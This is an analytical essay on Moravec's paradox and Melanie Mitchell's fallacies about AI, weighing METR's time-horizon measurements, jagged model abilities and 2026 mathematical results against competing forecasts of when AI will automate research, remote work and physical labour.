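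Suppose there were 25 tasks in each group. The correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines would then be zero. Now suppose researchers discuss all 50 tasks in the two interesting groups but only five in each of the others. Among the 60 tasks they discuss, the correlation would be −0.67, although the tasks themselves haven't changed.

Narayanan adds that people used to cite computer vision as proof of the paradox and stopped after machines became good at it. People drop tasks from the list of "easy things that are hard" once machines can do them, as has now happened with conversation, so the list can look right at any date.

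This is evidence against a reversed order, but not against Mitchell's weaker claim. In the example with 25 tasks in each group, how hard a task is for humans doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. There is also no natural way to count all possible tasks, and adding a thousand trivial ones to the top left would produce a positive correlation. To learn something useful, researchers have to choose a fixed set of tasks for a reason and measure how hard each one is for humans and for AI.

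METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this for software. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured human difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. They gathered 170 tasks, most of them in programming and related work, and recorded how often various models succeeded. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

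where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The value h is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

The logarithm of the time humans took explained about 83% of the variation in the models' average success across tasks. So within software, the inference that Mitchell calls a fallacy works rather well, at least when difficulty is measured by how long a task takes humans. One plausible reason is that longer tasks give any worker more chances to make a mistake. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 69-step task only about half the time, whatever the steps are.

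The time a task takes people can be a good guide to its difficulty for models within each domain and still mislead badly across domains, because the horizon differs from one domain to the next. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming, mathematics contests and science questions. A two-minute errand on a website was thus about as hard for the models as one to three hours of programming. These figures are from mid-2025, and METR found that the shorter horizons were growing at a similar pace to the others, so they must be much longer now.

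CogToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark published in January 2026, instead measures how easy a task is for people by the share who agree on an answer. On most of its tasks, models do better where people agree more. On one group of tasks, however, human agreement exceeds 90% but model accuracy is only 30% to 80%, an exception that the human figures alone would not reveal. Across the three data sets, the relationship between human and model difficulty is strong and positive in one, partial in CogToM, and absent in the school mathematics problems given to ChatGPT 3.5. None shows the general reversal that Moravec's paradox suggests.

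### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's own position has moved in the same direction. In *Jagged Intelligence* she adopts that term for AI that does very well on some problems and fails surprisingly on similar ones. She now argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at related things, whereas a machine's does not. She no longer lists easy things that machines do badly.

Mitchell keeps the central idea of her 2021 paper, that human standards mislead when people apply them to machines. She argues that bar exams and IQ tests rest on unstated assumptions about whoever takes them, such as that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. A high score may predict what a person can do at work but not what a language model can do there. It is a new form of the second fallacy to infer from a machine's success on a hard human test that it can do whatever a person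 with that score can do.

Her examples of failure vary in strength. The most concrete is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but a model may subtract the five. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details. Mitchell dates the finding to 2025, so it concerns models at least a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

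Newer models' ability to prove theorems is not a reason to dismiss the kiwi example, because Mitchell disputes the assumption that whoever can do the hard thing can do the easy one. Testing a current model on the kiwi problem would not settle much either, because the problem and its answer have been in print long enough to appear in training data. Mitchell herself describes this kind of contamination in GPT-4, which did very well on programming questions published before its training ended and much worse on later ones. A proper retest needs new problems of the same type.

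Her broader statement, that these systems "struggle with tasks that differ sufficiently from their training data", is easier to check. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to consist of such tasks, and ARC Prize does not publicly release the games it uses for scoring. GPT-6 Astra's results on it are strong evidence against the statement as a description of these systems in late 2026, although developers could have prepared with the public sample games. Perhaps the model would fail on tasks that differ still more, but then "sufficiently" risks meaning only "enough to make the model fail".

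Mitchell also mentions models that confidently summarize books that do not exist, and models that answer a question correctly but fail when it is reworded. General scores do not measure either problem. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on factual questions, but a model can get more facts right than its predecessors and still invent an answer when it doesn't know one.

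Models' abilities are jagged but still partly predictable. METR's curves show that their success on software tasks follows quite closely how long those tasks take people. The surprises in METR's data come mainly from comparing different kinds of work. For example, clicking through a website can be harder for a model than writing a program, which few people would expect.

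## How the fallacy is used in debates about AI timelines

Mitchell raised this fallacy, the second of four, in 2021 to cast doubt on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. Someone who sees a machine master Go, which few humans play well, may assume that the hard part is over and that human-level AI will soon follow. Mitchell doubted even moderate forecasts. She cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060, and she thinks the four fallacies give experts "a false sense of confidence" about the near term. She does not give a date of her own.

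### The 2021 replies

In April 2021, users debated Mitchell's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Moravec's paradox is important and underrated, but wrote that it "also cuts the other way". He argued that if chess and Go were easy for AI, we should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are too.

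Ngo starts from the same premise as Mitchell, that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines. If so, the fact that few people can do research mathematics is no reason to think that machines will take long to learn it. Ngo does not predict that they will learn it soon, and the premise alone would not justify that prediction.

Bill Benzon, a writer on language and the mind, answered him in July 2022. He wrote that chess and Go have a finite number of pieces, a finite board and a finite number of moves at each turn, while mathematics and physics are "radically open-ended and unbounded". This is a better kind of argument than one based on how hard the tasks are for humans, because it compares what the tasks demand of a machine. The mathematician Daniel Litt later made a similar point in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. He said that research,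 unlike contest mathematics, has no finite set of techniques known to be useful, and that models had not really solved problems that require creativity.

Mathematical results from 2026 support Ngo's view. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not mainly finding exceptions to general claims.

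It would still be wrong to call open problems easy for AI. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of them, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000. The model therefore made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten, though people had not solved any of them either.

Benzon was right that mathematics is open-ended, but this did not stop machines from succeeding at it. One likely reason is that a computer can check success in mathematics, as it can in Go. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. OpenAI also resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in September. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A proof can settle that question, but a new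 theory of physics needs experiments, so the results of 2026 support only the mathematical half of Ngo's suggestion.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also complained in the forum thread. He wanted sceptics such as Mitchell and Marcus to build models and make quantified predictions. He wrote that he could not even tell whether their timelines were longer or shorter than those of people who had published numbers. Carl Shulman replied that Mitchell did talk about timelines of more than a century "here and there". In 2023, Shulman interpreted one of her tweets as a vague retreat from those timelines.

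Muehlhauser had a point, because nobody can check the claim that AI is harder than we think without knowing how hard we think it is and how much harder it will be. But Ngo's reply contained no number either.

### How one premise supports two timelines

Forecasters have to say what will happen as well as when, because the same view of task difficulty can support either a short or a long timeline.

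Suppose machines take over research, which few people can do, before physical work, which most people can do. If progress continued at its present pace, AI would automate AI research in 2030, all other computer work in 2040 and all physical work in 2060 (these dates are invented). Someone who cares most about automated research would then have a shorter timeline than someone who cares about all work, even though they agree on when each task will be automated.

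They may still disagree about how much automated researchers would shorten the remaining 30 years of progress. If everything went five times faster, it would take six years, and AI would do all work by 2036. But perhaps faster research would shorten only the ten years of progress on computer work, while the following twenty would depend on building robots and recording data at the old speed. AI would then do all work by 2052, and even infinitely fast research could not make that happen before 2050.

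| Effect of automating AI research in 2030 (invented dates) | Other computer work | All work |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2040 | 2060 |
| All later progress twice as fast | 2035 | 2045 |
| All later progress five times as fast | 2032 | 2036 |
| Only progress on computer work five times as fast | 2032 | 2052 |

Mitchell's warning applies to someone who sees AI do research in 2030 and concludes from this alone that it will soon do everything else. A forecaster who instead expects the automated researchers to develop the missing capabilities avoids the fallacy, because this forecast does not assume that the same tasks are hard for humans and machines. That forecaster still needs a reason to think that a lack of research was what delayed those capabilities.

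### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil accepts the order of automation in this example but doubts the speed-up. In December 2024, he expected AI to take over software engineering early, along with the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, including those of AI research. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because it requires dexterity.

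The following March, Erdil (2025) defended this way of forecasting in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. The article reproduces a table of AI's abilities from Andrew Ng's 2016 article. The table includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but that for other tasks it is better to ask how hard they are for a machine, using the human brain as a guide.

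In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in April, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He estimates that people whose jobs can be done from home earn around $20 trillion a year worldwide. The chip maker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that sum in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run rate, but Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

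He also uses Moravec's paradox to argue that AI will be slower and more expensive than people imagine. Computers far outperform the brain only at tasks that evolution has not optimised it for. He estimates that they are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves on to more ordinary work.

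Erdil therefore assumes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. His rough threshold is the combined computation of all human brains, which is nearly 10^25 operations per second at 10^15 each. That is about 2,000 times the capacity of all NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. On present price trends, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations per second in 20 years. The result depends heavily on AI needing about as much computation as a brain for the same work, and Erdil admits that it could need more or less.

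Until then, AI would mainly lack agency and common sense. In a podcast from about the same time, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed how the model Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had seen enough guides to tell a player how to get out of a certain cave, yet it took around 72 hours to get out itself. Erdil thought AI was improving much more slowly at carrying out and adapting plans than at mathematics, and that the economy depended far more on the first skill. Barnett added that people overrate the importance of tasks few humans can do, when the most important tasks are so ordinary that nobody finds them impressive. This mistake resembles Mitchell's second fallacy but concerns a task's economic value instead of its difficulty for machines.

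In December, Erdil put AI research among the tasks to be automated early, but in April he wrote that automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. These claims are in some tension but compatible, because the first covers only the abstract reasoning parts of research and the second covers a researcher's whole job, including the messy details. Automating part of a job can still matter a great deal. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would go ten times faster. Erdil's better argument is that AI research also needs experiments, which require computing power and data no matter how many researchers there are.

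He makes a similar argument about mathematics, which he regards as only one input to technology, a field with hundreds of bottlenecks. The first weeks after OpenAI's October release fit this view. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, including practical ones, and a few weeks is far too short to test that prediction.

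Erdil's timeline forecasts have a mixed record. He acknowledged in the podcast that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and AI companies' revenue, and said the revenue mattered more to him. His estimate for remote work was about 40 years in November 2023, 30 in the podcast and 20 in the April essay. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in one direction should make the whole revision at once, and Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to infer a bias.

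More recent revenue figures are further evidence against Erdil's view. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Erdil's calculation used NVIDIA's revenue, so these figures do not refute it directly. But they show growth speeding up, and without a slowdown his method gives a date in the early 2030s.

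### The case that AI research will speed itself up

Those who expect much earlier dates think AI only has to become good at AI research. Much of that work is writing code and reasoning about experiments, which models already do well. Better models would do more of the research and produce still better models, which could then learn the remaining tasks, including the ones people find easy.

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

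Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

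Erdil did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right, he was wrong about this, because a doubling of the pace at a leading company is surely substantial. That pace is still far from the scenario to which he gave a 10% chance within a decade, in which algorithms improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. In the invented example, a doubling would bring the date for all work forward from 2060 to 2045 if it applied to every kind of progress.

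It may not apply so widely, because METR measured tasks with clear criteria for success and considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Outsiders also have to take much on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster progress may also have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR likewise thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

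In a July podcast reviewing the year's evidence, Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI. He calls the best attempts to measure it "odd experiments". In some, AI managers run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Physical work raises the same question more sharply. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could maintain and expand itself if every human died. This would require robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

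Lee and Cotra both expect machines to master thinking before they can replace people in physical work. Lee grants that an AI could direct a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people agreed to wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. He expects robots' hands, durability and repair costs to cause the delay. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, in which case smarter AI would remove much of the obstacle. Lee's best evidence is a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

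### Narayanan and Mitchell on forecasting

Arvind Narayanan prefers not to predict AI timelines from task difficulty at all. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that doing so leads to two opposite mistakes. People who think reasoning is easy for computers become alarmed that AI will soon run companies and governments, and some want to fund AI science at the expense of human scientists. Others are falsely reassured because they think robotics is hard, and they see no need to prepare for robots that take jobs. He says a breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow, like the one in computer vision.

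He thinks such predictions are also unnecessary, because new technology spreads slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Self-driving cars took so long to arrive that governments had plenty of time to plan for drivers' job losses, but they are only now reacting.

Narayanan calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, but AI's mathematical work in 2026 is evidence against that, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers. His point about slow adoption is stronger, though AI companies are an important exception. Hospitals and factories may need decades to reorganise around AI, whereas an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works. If METR is right about Anthropic, this is already happening, so new capabilities may arrive faster than Narayanan expects even if the rest of the economy adopts them slowly.

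In a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell objects to forecasts on other grounds. She argues that they rely on benchmarks, which have a poor record of predicting real-world success, and that jobs are more than collections of separate tasks. A worker has to see how the tasks relate to each other and adapt when something unexpected happens. Mitchell recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Ten years later, she writes, AI has replaced no radiologists, and there is a shortage of them.

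This objection resembles the second fallacy. A forecaster who pictures radiology as reading difficult scans leaves out whatever radiologists do so easily that they don't mention it. Mitchell also quotes Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work. By her account, they think it is impossible to forecast whether AI will automate particular jobs. That is a reasoned answer to Muehlhauser's demand for numbers, but it counts against confident long timelines as much as short ones. The failed predictions she lists were all too optimistic, but experts have also been too pessimistic, as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were about mathematics.

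One of the forecasts Mitchell criticises is now nearly due. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that "models doing all of what software engineers do end-to-end" might be 6 to 12 months away, or between July 2026 and January 2027. In early November, according to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. That work is partly research, so the finding does not directly test Amodei's claim about software engineers. But the finding means that, with about two months left, people at his own company were still doing some of the most important technical work.
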